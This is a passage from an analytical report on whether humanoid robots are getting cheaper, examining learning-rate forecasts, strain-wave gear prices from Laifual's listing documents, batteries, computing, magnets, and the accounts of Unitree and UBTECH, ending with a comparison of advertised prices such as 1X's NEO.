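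Trade barriers can slow learning too. In *The structure of technological learning*, Atouife and Jenkins (2026) found that cost forecasts for machines that split water to make hydrogen varied widely depending on whether Chinese and Western factories were assumed to learn from each other. Suppose American robot makers had a sixteenth of world production and learned only from their own output. They would be four doublings behind, so at a 20% learning rate their costs would be 2.4 times (1 ÷ 0.8^4) what they would be if they learned from production worldwide. In solar power, for example, protectionism separated Japanese panel prices from the world average after 2010.

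### From solar panels to robots

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper about how advanced AI might speed up technology and industry, applies the solar learning rate to humanoids in a footnote. It assumes that makers have built 100,000 so far and that annual production grows 100,000-fold, from 10,000 to a billion. That is about 16.6 doublings. If each doubling cuts the cost by 20%, the cost falls by about 97.5% (0.8^16.6 ≈ 0.025).

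The arithmetic is correct, but a 100,000-fold increase in cumulative production would mean 10 billion robots, more than one for every person alive. Production could reach a billion robots a year well before then. If annual production doubled every year until it reached that rate, cumulative production would be about 2 billion. It would have doubled 14.3 times, and the cost would have fallen by 96%.

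The choice of learning rate matters far more. At 7%, which is within the accelerator engineers' range, the cost falls by only 70% (0.93^16.6 ≈ 0.30). The next table applies different rates to the $35,000 parts bill, with no cost floor.

| Learning rate | After 10 doublings | After 16.6 doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | $21,000 | $14,900 |
| 7% | $16,900 | $10,500 |
| 20% | $3,760 | $860 |
| 40% | $210 | $7 |

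The typical family in a lower-middle-income country earns enough to buy $860 of parts in less than four months, but takes more than three and a half years to earn $10,500.

The footnote cites Benjamin Todd's *How quickly could robots scale up?*, which gives what Todd calls order-of-magnitude estimates. Solar costs fell by 20% per doubling, and estimates for other industries range from 5 to 40%, so Todd takes 20% as a reasonable middle value. At that rate, ten doublings would cut the cost of a $100,000 robot to about $10,000, roughly what it costs to make a car. Since a humanoid needs only about a tenth of a car's materials, Todd thinks a further tenfold fall to $1,000 is plausible, but he doubles that to $2,000 in case the parts for fine movement stay hard to make.

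Todd's range, from $7 to $14,900 in the table, covers almost every possible outcome. The comparison with cars is also weak, because weight is a poor guide to cost. A phone costs far more per kilogram than a car, and most of the difficulty of making a strain-wave gear is in shaping and hardening the steel. One reader replied to Todd that surgical robots and chip-making machines, which are still partly built by hand, are a better comparison. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* also cites Todd's estimates, so its agreement with the other two is not independent evidence.

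Solar panels also have a stable unit of output, the watt, while humanoids keep changing. A learning curve for the actuators in Optimus's hands would show rapid progress between the second and third generations, even though the whole hands seem to have become more expensive.

### What factory robots show

Industrial robots are more like humanoids than solar panels are, because they also depend on motors, gearboxes and controllers. *Industrial Robot Cost Declines Should Trigger Tipping Points in Demand* (Korus, 2017), an analysis for the investment firm ARK Invest, gives the best-known learning rate for them, "roughly 50%". Korus forecast that an industrial robot would cost less than $11,000 by 2025 and that annual sales would reach 3.4 million. Boston Consulting Group expected about $24,000, because it thought material costs would stop the decline. Korus replied that 3D printing could cut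 the use and weight of materials by up to 75%.

Boston Consulting Group came much closer. Average revenue per industrial robot fell from about $31,100 in 2018 to $25,600 in 2024, according to Interact Analysis figures in The Robot Report. Sales fell short too. The International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026) reports just over 600,000 installations in 2025, less than a fifth of the forecast.

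Weak sales don't fully explain why prices stayed high. Factories installed about 3 million robots from 2019 to 2024, and perhaps 4 million had been made before then, so cumulative production grew by about 75%, or 0.8 doublings. At a 50% learning rate, that growth would have cut the average price by 43%, to about $17,800, but the price fell by only 18%. That implies a learning rate of about 21%, or 40% after adjusting for US inflation.

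Neither of those rates is reliable. They are based on less than one doubling, and a shift towards smaller robots could have lowered the average. Interact Analysis also found that many newer brands had given up profit to win market share, so prices probably fell faster than costs.

ARK's data have further problems. EY, the accounting and consulting firm, quotes ARK's average price as $47,000 in 2011 and $23,000 in 2022. The 2022 figure is lower than Interact Analysis's for 2024, even though Interact Analysis reported a temporary price surge in 2022. *ARK Disrupt Issue 169* estimated that costs were falling by 20% a year by comparing a commercial robot that sold for $25,000 with a university design that its developers thought they could build for $5,000. The gap between a product's price and a prototype's projected cost is a poor measure of how fast the industry's costs are falling.

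A high learning rate for industrial robots would be hard to apply to humanoids in any case. IFR's *Global Robot Demand in Factories Doubles Over 10 Years* (2025) reports that annual installations took about ten years to double, so even a modest yearly fall in price gives a high learning rate, as it does for milk. Denain and Rivière estimate that humanoid output has been doubling every six months. If the cost of parts fell 50% with each doubling, the 16.6 doublings in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* would reduce it from $35,000 to 35 cents.

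## Are actuators and batteries getting cheaper?

The gears in robot joints have become much cheaper since 2023, but it is less clear that complete joints have. The best price record comes from Zhejiang Laifual Drive, the second-largest Chinese supplier of strain-wave gears for robots by shipments, after Leaderdrive. The business chapter, *業務*, of the document for its Hong Kong listing on 30 June 2026 gives an average price per gear of 795 yuan (about $114 at 7 yuan to the dollar) in 2023, 722 yuan in 2024 and 571 yuan (about $82) in 2025, when sales doubled.

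The table adds figures for early 2026 from Laifual Drive's *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended 30 June 2026* (2026).

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gears sold | 115,300 | 142,800 | 291,500 | 239,500 |
| Average price per gear, yuan | 795 | 722 | 571 | about 499 |
| Cost per gear, yuan | about 563 | about 545 | about 433 | 351 |
| Gross margin on gears | 29.9% | 24.7% | 24.6% | 29.6% |

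The costs for 2023 to 2025 are revenue minus gross profit, divided by the number of gears. These costs and the 2026 price include a few bearings and flanges that Laifual sells with the gears. These parts probably also explain why the average prices in an earlier draft of the financial chapter, *財務資料*, are slightly higher, at 802, 724 and 573 yuan.

### Why this is not a clean learning curve

By the end of 2025 Laifual had sold just over 870,000 gears, twice as many as by the end of 2023. The average price fell 28% over that doubling. The apparent learning rate is therefore 28% for the two years together, but it is 21% for 2024 alone and 33% for 2025 alone, and the price fell for different reasons in the two years.

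In 2024 most of the price drop came out of Laifual's profit. Including bearings and flanges, the price fell by 78 yuan and the cost by only 17. The company says it cut some prices to win market share and hired production workers ahead of demand. It also sold more small gears, which need less metal and machine time.

Laifual attributes the 2025 fall in prices mainly to small gears. Gasgoo's *Laifual Drive Launches IPO, Plans to List on June 30* describes the whole three-year decline as a price war with Leaderdrive. But Laifual's margin hardly changed in 2025, so its costs must have fallen about as fast as its prices, which fits the company's explanation better.

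The shift to small gears explains only part of the fall in average cost. Between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, gears of 52 mm or less grew from 5.1% to 10.6% of shipments, while the average cost per gear fell from 482 yuan to 351. Even if small gears cost nothing to make, the shift would have lowered the average by only 28 yuan, to 454. The other 103 yuan must have come from larger factories, better processes or a change in the mix of gears above 52 mm. Laifual moved into a new factory in August 2025 and more than doubled its output, so some of the saving may be a one-off.

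Robot makers got most of that saving. Laifual's costs and margins imply that its average price fell from about 608 yuan to 499, so customers received 109 of the 131 yuan saved.

Skiving is a faster way to cut gear teeth. The cutter and the gear spin together at an angle, and the cutter peels metal away continuously. Laifual says that skiving reduces the machining time for a core part from two or three hours to less than 15 minutes. The cost of the whole gear fell by only 23% from 2023 to 2025, because the steel still needs heat treatment and each gear still needs bearings, assembly and testing.

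Materials made up about a third of Laifual's cost of sales in 2023 and 2024, before it sold many complete joints. Their prices show no clear downward trend. According to price indices in the listing document's industry chapter, *行業概覽*, steel was 2% cheaper in 2024 than in 2020, while aluminium was 69% more expensive. Bearings cost about 9% more per tonne.

### Leaderdrive and Harmonic Drive

The industry chapter also gives 2025 revenue and unit sales in China for Laifual's main competitors. They are unnamed, but their founding dates, cities and stock exchanges match those of Leaderdrive and Japan's Harmonic Drive Systems. Dividing revenue by units gives an average price for each.

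| Sales in China, 2025 | Gears | Revenue, million yuan | Average price, yuan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaderdrive | 374,000 | 360 | about 960 |
| Laifual | 291,000 | 167 | about 570 |
| Harmonic Drive Systems | 60,000 | 115 | about 1,900 |

Harmonic Drive's average gear price is twice Leaderdrive's and more than three times Laifual's. Some of that gap must come from differences in size and specification, since a large gear for a factory arm costs more than a small one for a humanoid's wrist. But a robot maker that needs 20 gears would pay about $5,500 at Harmonic Drive's average price and $1,600 at Laifual's.

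Harmonic Drive has little room to match Chinese prices at its current costs. According to Quartr's *Harmonic Drive Systems (6324) Q2 2026 earnings summary* (2025), it had sales of 27.8 billion yen in the six months to September 2025 and an operating profit of 465 million yen, or 1.7% of sales. A year earlier it had made a loss.

Laifual's prices may not be sustainable either. It lost 4.1 million yuan in the first half of 2026, even excluding one-off listing costs, share awards to staff and an accounting charge. It is also raising money for factories that could make another 800,000 gears a year, though sales in China were below 1.4 million in 2025. If humanoid sales disappoint, the extra capacity could push gear prices below cost until weaker suppliers closed.

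The consultancy CIC, which Laifual paid to write the market study, expects a slower decline. By its figures, the number of gears sold for robots in China grew by 17.2% a year from 2021 to 2025 and revenue by 8.9%, so the average price fell by about 7% a year. For 2025 to 2030, it forecasts that the number sold will grow by 72.4% a year and revenue by 59.8%, which again implies that the price will fall by about 7% a year. Under Wright's law, such a jump in output should make prices fall much faster. CIC also expects humanoids to grow from 11% of demand to 82%, and because they use smaller gears, this shift alone should lower the average price. Its forecast therefore implies that production experience will lower prices very little.

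### Complete joints

Laifual also sells joint modules, which combine a gear with a motor and a position sensor. Their average price rose from 2,010 yuan in 2023 to 2,432 in 2024 and 7,074 in 2025, while sales grew from 451 to 6,246 units. A learning curve fitted to these numbers would show prices rising as cumulative sales grow.

In 2024 Laifual introduced low-voltage modules with a brake and built-in drive electronics, and in 2025 it added housings and waterproof cables for some customers. Because the product changed, the average price doesn't show whether an unchanged module became cheaper. Gross margins on modules and robot arms together rose from 4.3% to 25.5% over the same year, which suggests that Laifual became more efficient at making them but didn't pass the savings on to customers.

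An average gear, at 571 yuan, makes up only 8% of the price of a 7,074-yuan module, so halving gear prices would make the module about 4% cheaper. CIC estimates that a humanoid uses about 20 strain-wave gears, the top of Gasgoo's range of 14 to 20. At Laifual's average prices, 20 gears cost about $2,270 in 2023 and $1,430 in early 2026. The saving of roughly $850 is 2.4% of a $35,000 parts bill.

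Twenty complete actuator modules at the 2025 average price would cost about $20,000. That is near the top of the $14,000 to $21,000 that McKinsey's cost shares imply for all the actuators in such a robot, so the price is plausible for a joint bought from a supplier. But nine of these modules would cost more than all the parts in Unitree's G1. Unitree has saved far more by using simple gearboxes and making its own motors than it could have saved from three years of falling gear prices.

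### Screws, motors and hands

There is much less evidence on other actuator parts. *The Humanoid Actuation Report* (2026), a commercial supply-chain study by humanoid.guide, describes some parts as getting cheaper quickly and others as constrained by having only a few suppliers.

Planetary roller screws, which move the knees and ankles of some robots, are among the parts that aren't getting cheaper. A single machining operation, probably grinding the thread inside the nut, limits how many the industry can make. Chinese firms are adding capacity, which should lower prices once they master that step. Published estimates of the humanoid roller-screw market for the same past year differ by more than a factor of ten, so any average price derived from them would be nearly meaningless.

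The large motors in a humanoid's arms and legs are getting cheaper. According to humanoid.guide, Chinese competition is changing prices so quickly that any published figure soon goes out of date. Many robot makers buy these motors as a bare rotor and stator, the turning and fixed parts, and build them into the joint themselves. The motors resemble ones that factories already make for other machines, so new suppliers can enter the market fairly easily.

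Fingers need a different kind of motor, a few millimetres to a couple of centimetres across, with no iron core in its winding. Only a handful of companies make these motors well enough, and new hand designs use up to four times as many motors as earlier ones. humanoid.guide expects hand costs to fall sharply, but more slowly than the cost of the rest of the robot, so hands would make up a larger share of the total. Hand prices already differ by more than a factor of ten, and the price of a cheap hand that only opens and closes is a poor guide to the future price of one that can fold a shirt.

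Force sensors have fallen in price more steeply than any other humanoid part, according to the same study. This matters most for robots with strain-wave gears. In a joint with a simple low-ratio gearbox, the robot can use the motor's current to estimate how hard it is pushing, at no extra cost. Friction in a strain-wave gear hides much of that signal, so makers usually add a sensor, and humanoid.guide contrasts a "$1,000 sense" with a "$0 sense". If sensors become cheap enough, these more precise joints will lose one of their cost disadvantages.

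### Magnets

Most robot motors use neodymium magnets. Magnets that run hot usually also contain dysprosium or terbium, which help them keep their strength at high temperatures. China makes most of the world's permanent magnets, and in April 2025 it began requiring export licences for seven rare-earth elements, including dysprosium and terbium, and for magnets that contain them. That month, Elon Musk told Tesla's investors that the rule had affected production of the company's Optimus robot, and that China wanted an assurance that the magnets were not for military use.

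Higher magnet prices alone would raise the cost of a humanoid only slightly. Some humanoids need 3.5 kg of magnets, which would cost $280 at an assumed price of $80 per kilogram. If that price tripled, the magnets would cost $560 more, adding 1.6% to a $35,000 parts bill.

Delays in magnet supply can cost a robot maker far more than higher magnet prices. A factory that lacks only magnets can't finish its motors, but it still has to pay its staff, rent and loans. Suppose a maker plans to build 1,000 robots in three months and spends $3 million on factory overheads in that time. If a late licence halves its output, overheads rise from $3,000 to $6,000 per robot, and that increase is more than five times the extra cost of the magnets. Makers can hold larger stocks or pay more for magnets from elsewhere. They can also use weaker magnets without rare earths, but then the motor has to be heavier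 to produce the same torque, and the joints below it have to carry the extra weight.

The 2025 rule covered magnets but not finished motors, so it also gave foreign robot makers a reason to buy whole motors from China. That may be the cheapest option for any one company, but it makes the industry more dependent on China, whose licences caused the problem.

### Batteries

Battery prices have a much longer and clearer record than gear prices. BloombergNEF, an energy research firm, found in its December 2025 survey that the average lithium-ion pack cost $108 per kilowatt-hour, 8% less than a year earlier. Packs for electric cars averaged $99, and packs for grid storage averaged $70.

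Published estimates of battery learning rates, the percentage by which price falls with each doubling of cumulative production, differ widely. Nykvist and Nilsson (2015), in *Rapidly falling costs of battery packs for electric vehicles*, put the rate for car packs at 6 to 9%. Ziegler and Trancik (2021), in *Re-examining rates of lithium-ion battery technology improvement and cost decline*, found 20% for lithium-ion cells of all types, rather than finished packs, over a much longer period, 1992 to 2016. The price halves after about three doublings at 20%, but takes about nine at 7.5%, the midpoint of the range for car packs.

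Battery prices, like camera prices, will depend on other industries. A million robots with a 1 kWh battery each would need 1 GWh of batteries, while the world already uses more than 1,000 GWh a year, mostly in cars.

A 1 kWh pack would cost $108 at BloombergNEF's average price. A robot maker would probably pay more, because it orders fewer and smaller packs. Tripling the price to allow for this gives $324. The calculation below shows how halving battery prices would affect a robot that sells for $30,000 at a 35% gross margin.

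| | At the survey average | At three times the average |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of a 1 kWh pack | $108 | $324 |
| Saving in parts if the price halves | $54 | $162 |
| Fall in the robot's price (saving ÷ 0.65) | $83 | $249 |
| Share of a $30,000 price | 0.3% | 0.8% |

McKinsey's estimate of battery costs is much higher, partly because some robots have larger packs. Even with that estimate, halving battery prices would cut the parts bill by only 2.5 to 5%.

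Better batteries could help households more by letting robots work longer than by lowering prices. A robot that draws 400 watts would empty a 1 kWh pack in two and a half hours. If a pack of the same weight held twice as much energy, the robot could work for five hours.

### Computing and memory

The computer is the part that has become more expensive. In August 2025 Nvidia launched Jetson Thor, a computer for humanoids and other robots, at $2,999 per module for orders of at least 1,000. The developer kit, a ready-to-use version for engineers, cost $3,499, up from $1,999 for the previous generation's kit. Nvidia advertises about 7.5 times as much AI computing power as the previous generation, so each calculation costs far less. But robot makers now spend more on computers because they have used the extra power to run larger AI models instead of buying a smaller computer.

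The module costs $2,999, about 9% of a $35,000 parts bill. It would add a third to the parts cost of a basic G1, which uses much less computing power. A maker could save money by running the largest models on a computer elsewhere in the house or in a data centre, but the robot would then depend on a network connection for part of its work.

Memory became more expensive in 2026 because AI data centres were buying so much of it. Nvidia's Jetson Thor has 128 gigabytes of memory, several times as much as a typical laptop, so a price rise of $6 per gigabyte would add $768 to the cost of making it. If Nvidia passed that on, it would offset nine-tenths of what a robot maker has saved since 2023 by buying Laifual's gears.

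## How much cheaper have whole robots become?

From 2023 to 2025 the average price of a Unitree humanoid fell 72%, but the cost of making one fell only about 16%. Both figures come from the audited accounts in Unitree's *招股说明书* (2026), the prospectus for its Shanghai listing. Most other evidence on humanoid costs consists of outsiders' estimates.

| Unitree humanoids | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
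| Robots sold | 5 | 412 | 5,215 |
| Revenue, million yuan | 2.97 | 107.3 | 867.8 |
| Production cost, million yuan | 0.37 | 33.0 | 319.6 |
| Average price, yuan | 593,400 | 260,400 | 166,400 |
| Unit cost, yuan | 73,200 | 80,100 | 61,300 |
| Gross profit per robot, yuan | 520,200 | 180,400 | 105,100 |
| Gross margin | 87.67% | 69.26% | 63.18% |

The unit cost is production cost divided by robots sold, which for 2025 is 319.6 million yuan ÷ 5,215, or about 61,300 yuan. Multiplying the average price by the share left after the gross margin gives the same answer: 166,400 × (1 − 0.6318) = 61,300. Unitree counts a robot as sold only once the customer has accepted it, so the 5,215 sold in 2025 is lower than the 5,511 it shipped and the 5,716 it made.

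At 7 yuan to the dollar, the average humanoid in 2025 sold for $23,800 and cost $8,750 to make. SemiAnalysis's estimate of $8,976 for the parts in a G1 is about right or slightly high, since Unitree's $8,750 also includes labour and factory overheads.

### Margin, product mix and real savings

The average price fell by 427,000 yuan in two years and the unit cost by 11,900, so lower gross profit per robot accounts for 97% of the price drop. From 2024 to 2025, the price fell by 94,000 yuan and the unit cost by 18,800, so lower costs accounted for a fifth of the drop.

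The product mix also changed. All five humanoids sold in 2023 were early versions of the full-size H1. Unitree launched the smaller G1 in May 2024, and it soon became the company's best-selling humanoid. Unitree added the R1, which is smaller still, and the full-size H2 in 2025. Unitree says the G1 has a lower price, unit cost and gross margin than the H1, so a shift towards the G1 lowers all three averages.

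The 2023 unit cost is a poor starting point. The average cost rose by 9% in 2024, from 73,200 yuan for an H1 to 80,100 yuan across H1s and G1s. If G1s cost less to make than H1s, an H1 must have cost more than 80,100 yuan that year. Later H1s may have had more equipment, or Unitree may have charged some of the work on the first five to its research budget. The company considers the price and margin of that first batch not comparable with later years.

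Even the fall in unit cost from 2024 to 2025 could be partly or wholly due to a change in the mix of models sold. Suppose that H1s sold for 593,400 yuan and smaller robots for 166,400 in both years. If H1s were 22% of sales in 2024 and none in 2025, the average price would have fallen by as much as it did with no price cuts. The table shows how much the cost of making the smaller robots would have fallen under that assumption, depending on what an H1 cost to make.

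| Assumed unit cost of an H1 in 2024 | Implied unit cost of a smaller robot in 2024 | Real saving by 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 80,100 yuan | 80,100 yuan | 23% |
| 100,000 yuan | 74,400 yuan | 18% |
| 120,000 yuan | 68,800 yuan | 11% |
| 147,000 yuan | 61,200 yuan | none |

The true saving is probably nearer the top of the table. Unitree says it cut prices in 2025, so fewer H1s would be enough to account for the 2024 average. The less the mix of models changed, the more of the fall in cost was a true saving. Sales of the cheaper R1 would imply a smaller saving, though sales of the H2 would partly offset this effect.

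Unitree's factory costs are separate evidence that production became more efficient. Across the whole company, factory labour costs per robot sold fell 31%, from about 2,760 yuan in 2024 to 1,910 in 2025, and factory overheads per robot fell 26%. These figures include four-legged robots and a few components that Unitree sells separately. Humanoids made up a larger share of the 2025 total and presumably take longer to assemble, so the improvement for any one model may have been greater. Unitree attributes the lower costs to standardised procedures, more practised workers and larger volumes.

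Cutting labour and overheads further would not make humanoids much cheaper. They made up only 18% of production costs in 2025, and less for humanoids, which use proportionally more material. Unitree still assembles its robots mostly by hand, with many workers from outside contractors, and its machinery was worth only 11.2 million yuan ($1.6 million) at the end of 2025. Even if automation eliminated all labour and overheads at no cost, the average humanoid would still cost more than 50,000 yuan to make.

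The rest is materials, and Unitree spends half of its materials budget on machined, cast and plastic parts. Electronic components account for 22%, and electrical items such as batteries for another 22%. The company says prices for its main materials have been broadly stable, but it credits cheaper purchasing for some of its savings. Both could be true if it switched suppliers or redesigned parts, but the accounts don't separate these effects.

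### The implied learning rate

By the end of 2024 Unitree had sold 417 humanoids, and by the end of 2025 it had sold 5,632. That is 13.5 times as many, or 3.76 doublings. Over the same period the average unit cost fell to 76.5% of its earlier level. The learning rate is therefore:

1 − 0.765^(1/3.76) ≈ 0.07, or 7%

The average price fell to 63.9% of its earlier level, which gives 11%. Both rates are well below the 20% that many forecasts assume.

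The result depends heavily on the starting year and on which robots count as experience. Unitree's humanoids share parts with its four-legged robots, so its engineers and suppliers had already learned a lot before the first H1. In three years the company sold 33,294 four-legged robots, almost six for every humanoid, according to China Daily's *Unitree IPO draws spotlight to China's fast-growing humanoid robot sector*.

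| What counts as cumulative production | Period | Doublings | Learning rate on cost | Learning rate on price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoids sold | 2024–2025 | 3.8 | 7% | 11% |
| Humanoids made | 2024–2025 | 3.5 | 7% | 12% |
| Humanoids sold | 2023–2025 | 10.1 | 2% | 12% |
| Humanoids and four-legged robots sold since 2023 | 2024–2025 | 1.9 | 13% | 21% |

In January 2026, Unitree announced 2025 output at least 784 humanoids higher than the figure in the prospectus. The company may have defined output differently, but using the higher number leaves the learning rate on cost at about 7%.

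Counting the four-legged robots nearly doubles the learning rate because it reduces the number of doublings. Future doublings also take longer because the company has to double a larger total. A forecaster who applies the 13% rate to humanoid production alone would therefore predict costs that are much too low.

Two yearly averages are very weak evidence for any learning curve. A curve can always pass exactly through two points, which leaves no error to judge the fit by. In Farmer and Lafond's basic model, a ten-year forecast based on one yearly change has nearly four times the squared error of one based on five. The changing mix adds an error their formula leaves out. If the real saving in 2025 was 11% instead of 23%, the learning rate on cost was 3%.

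Ten more doublings would take Unitree from about 6,000 humanoids to about 6 million. The unit cost would fall from $8,750 to about $4,200 at a learning rate of 7%, or to $940 at 20%. For the typical household in a lower-middle-income country, $4,200 is almost a year and a half's income and $940 is about four months' income.

### The four-legged precedent

Unitree has sold four-legged robots since 2017, and their accounts follow a different pattern. Costs fell faster than prices, and the gross margin rose.

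| Unitree four-legged robots | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robots sold | 3,121 | 7,136 | 23,037 |
| Average price, yuan | 38,300 | 32,300 | 30,300 |
| Unit cost, yuan | 21,500 | 15,600 | 13,100 |
| Gross margin | 43.71% | 51.65% | 56.72% |

The unit cost fell by 39% in two years, or about 8,400 yuan, and the price fell by 21%, or about 8,000 yuan. Unitree therefore passed nearly all of the saving on to buyers. Gross profit per robot hardly changed, at around 17,000 yuan, but it became a larger percentage of the lower price.

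Unitree says that the Go2, its cheaper consumer model, made up a larger share of its sales in 2024, which lowered the average price. Sales of its industrial B2 series later raised the average margin. Competition also led the company to cut prices.

The learning rate depends on how many four-legged robots Unitree sold before 2023. If it had sold none, cumulative sales doubled 3.4 times from the end of 2023 to the end of 2025, and the learning rate on cost was 14%. If it had already sold 5,000, an assumed figure, cumulative sales doubled 2.2 times and the rate was 20%. These rates are more encouraging than the 7% for humanoids and similar to the 13% from counting both types together. Shared parts may therefore explain much of the difference between the two products.

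Unitree's cheapest model suggests a much steeper fall in price than the averages do. 郑 (2026), in *宇树科技IPO路演 募资近半投向“大脑”研发*, reports that the Go2 Air starts at less than 10,000 yuan, or about $1,400. That is a third of the average price of Unitree's four-legged robots in 2025 and less than their average unit cost. Unitree must either make this model for far less than the average or earn little or nothing on it. The same applies to the R1 Air, a humanoid that starts at 29,900 yuan, less than half the average humanoid's unit cost in 2025.

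Unitree's humanoid margin fell by 24 percentage points from 2023 to 2025, while its four-legged margin rose by 13, although 郑 also describes the margins on the company's main products as fairly stable. In 2023, a humanoid sold for about eight times its unit cost, but a four-legged robot sold for less than twice its unit cost. Unitree could therefore cut humanoid prices quickly without lowering production costs much, while large price cuts on four-legged robots required lower costs.

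### Other makers

UBTECH sells larger and much more expensive humanoids, mostly to factories and warehouses. In the first half of 2026, its full-size models brought in 590 million yuan from 921 sales, at a gross margin of 66.8%, according to *优必选，追上了宇树？* (王璐, 2026). Over the year, revenue had grown by 1,445%, the number sold by 1,946.7% and the margin by 19.5 percentage points. The figures for the first half of 2025 can be calculated from these increases.

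| UBTECH full-size humanoids | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Robots sold | 45 | 921 |
| Revenue, million yuan | 38 | 590 |
| Average price, yuan | 849,000 | 641,000 |
| Gross margin | 47.3% | 66.8% |
| Unit cost, yuan | 447,000 | 213,000 |

UBTECH's price fell by 25% while its unit cost fell by 52%, a pattern closer to that of Unitree's four-legged robots than to that of Unitree's humanoids. UBTECH's cumulative sales, counted from the start of 2025, grew from 45 to 2,000, or 5.5 doublings. This gives a learning rate of about 13%, meaning that unit cost fell by about 13% with each doubling.

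The starting figure may be as unreliable as Unitree's for 2023. With only 45 sales, the factory's fixed costs were spread over few robots, which raised the cost of each one. UBTECH also sells complete systems to industry, so its revenue and costs per robot may include software or installation. Some of the price is also still unpaid. 甲子光年's *同样卖超10亿元，优必选和宇树的财务曲线为何反着来？* (2026) reports that customers owed the whole company 1.68 billion yuan at the end of June, more than its revenue for the half-year. If some robot buyers never pay, UBTECH will have received less than 641,000 yuan per robot.

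UBTECH's unit cost of 213,000 yuan (about $30,400) is not far below Bank of America's estimate of $35,000 for the parts in a typical Chinese-built humanoid. It is also 3.5 times Unitree's average unit cost. Adult-sized robots for physical work are therefore likely to cost more to make than the robots that dominate Unitree's sales.

Unitree's prospectus gives company-wide gross margins for two smaller Chinese makers, Leju and DEEP Robotics. The margin at Leju, whose main business has shifted from small educational humanoids to full-size ones, fell from 50% in 2023 to 41% in 2025. The margin at DEEP Robotics, which makes mainly four-legged robots, rose from 33% to 53% over the same period. Unitree's own margins also fell on humanoids and rose on four-legged robots, whereas UBTECH's humanoid margin rose. The figures for Leju and DEEP Robotics don't separate the effects of price cuts from those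 of changes in costs or product mix.

### How far prices can fall without cheaper production

Unitree could still cut its humanoid prices substantially by lowering its margin. With a unit cost of 61,300 yuan and a gross margin of 35%, its average price would be 61,300 ÷ 0.65, or about 94,300 yuan ($13,500). That is 43% below the 2025 average, without any improvement in production. But the company can make this cut only once, and afterwards prices can fall only as fast as costs.

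A margin of 35% may also be close to the lowest that Unitree can afford for now, because gross profit has to cover research and selling costs. 甲子光年 reports that in the first half of 2026 Unitree spent 11.8% of its revenue on research and 14.2% on selling. At a 35% gross margin, this spending would leave only 9% of revenue for management, tax and profit. These costs should take a smaller share as sales grow, but in that half-year they took twice as much as a year earlier.

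Unitree's gross margin has continued to shrink. Across all its products, including four-legged robots and components, it fell by 4.2 percentage points year on year to 56% in the first half of 2026. Revenue still grew by 48.54%, but more slowly than before. Hong Kong China News Agency's *宇樹科技發布科創板上市公告書* (2026) reports that the company attributes the slowdown to its larger size, less excitement about the industry and stronger competition. Unitree's stock of parts and robots grew by 82% in six months. If much of that stock is finished robots, Unitree may cut prices to sell them, whatever they cost to make.

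Output has grown much faster than revenue. Unitree had made 18,000 two-legged humanoids by July 2026, according to a company poster cited in Yicai's *宇树科技股价坐上“过山车”，人形机器人泡沫破了？* (2026). That is nearly three times the total at the end of 2025, or about one and a half doublings. At a learning rate of 7%, the unit cost would have fallen by about 10%, to 55,000 yuan. If the next annual accounts show a much lower unit cost, the cause could be faster learning or a larger share of R1s in the mix.

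With a unit cost of 55,000 yuan and a 35% margin, the average price of a robot would be about 85,000 yuan, or $12,100. The typical household in a lower-middle-income country would need more than four years' income to buy one.

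## What do the advertised prices include?

Customers have paid only two of five widely quoted low prices for humanoids and home robots: 29,900 yuan for Unitree's R1 Air, and $1,688 for the A3 from Nori Robotics, a San Francisco start-up. 1X, a company founded in Norway, has set a pre-order price of $20,000 for its NEO. Tesla has a target price of $20,000 to $30,000 for Optimus. The Chinese maker EngineAI has given a cost of less than 100,000 yuan but has not named a model.

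The robots also differ greatly in size and ability. The table adds Unitree's H2, an adult-sized robot that American resellers already offer.

| Robot | Advertised figure | Status in late 2026 | Height and weight | Load per arm | Hands | Housework |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1X NEO | $20,000, or $499 a month | Pre-order; public still waiting in October | 168 cm, 30 kg | 8 kg | 22 joints each | Laundry, dishwasher and tidying, often with a remote operator |
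| Tesla Optimus | $20,000–30,000 | Target; none delivered outside Tesla | 173 cm, 73 kg | 4.5 kg at arm's length | Five fingers, design unfinished | Factory jobs come first |
| Unitree R1 Air | 29,900 yuan, or $4,900 abroad | Customers pay it; number delivered unknown | 123 cm, 27 kg | About 2 kg | Fixed fists | None |
| Nori A3 | $1,688 | Customers pay it; probably a hundred or so delivered | 69–145 cm, 20 kg, on wheels | 1.5 kg | Simple grippers | Basic tasks, once the buyer has trained it |
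| EngineAI, no model named | Below 100,000 yuan | Statement about cost | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | "Practical" tasks |
| Unitree H2 | $68,900 | Reseller's price | 180 cm, 70 kg | 8 kg | Ten fingers | Sold for research |

NEO's measurements come from iFixit, a repair-guide site, and the H2's come from the reseller RobotLAB. The load for Optimus comes from Tesla's 2021 announcement of the robot.

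The H2 costs 14 times as much as the R1 Air. Part of the difference is RobotLAB's mark-up, since it charges $23,700 for a G1 that Unitree sells directly for $13,500. Without the same percentage mark-up, the H2 would cost about $39,000, still eight times the price of the R1 Air.

### NEO

The $20,000 price of 1X's Neo covers ownership, priority delivery, a three-year warranty and premium support, according to SlashGear's *Yes, The Neo Robot Is Real*. Customers reserve a robot with a refundable $200 deposit. Koetsier's *1X Kicks Off Full-Scale Production of Humanoid Robot Neo* reports that 1X took 10,000 pre-orders in five days in October 2025. Those orders would bring in $200 million at full price, but the deposits total only $2 million.

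1X has since opened a factory in California that can build 10,000 robots in its first year, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI-backed 1X opens California factory targeting 10,000 home humanoid robots*. The Robot Report found that the factory's early robots went to research and to tests in employees' homes. In 1X's *NEO Factory*, chief executive Bernt Børnich wrote that the company would keep revising NEO "until it's ready for the general audience". 1X planned its first private deliveries by the end of 2026, according to heise online's *1X to deliver humanoid household robot Neo to US customers in 2026*, but Mchunu (2026), in *1X NEO Review (2026)*, still described NEO as a pre-order on 9 October.

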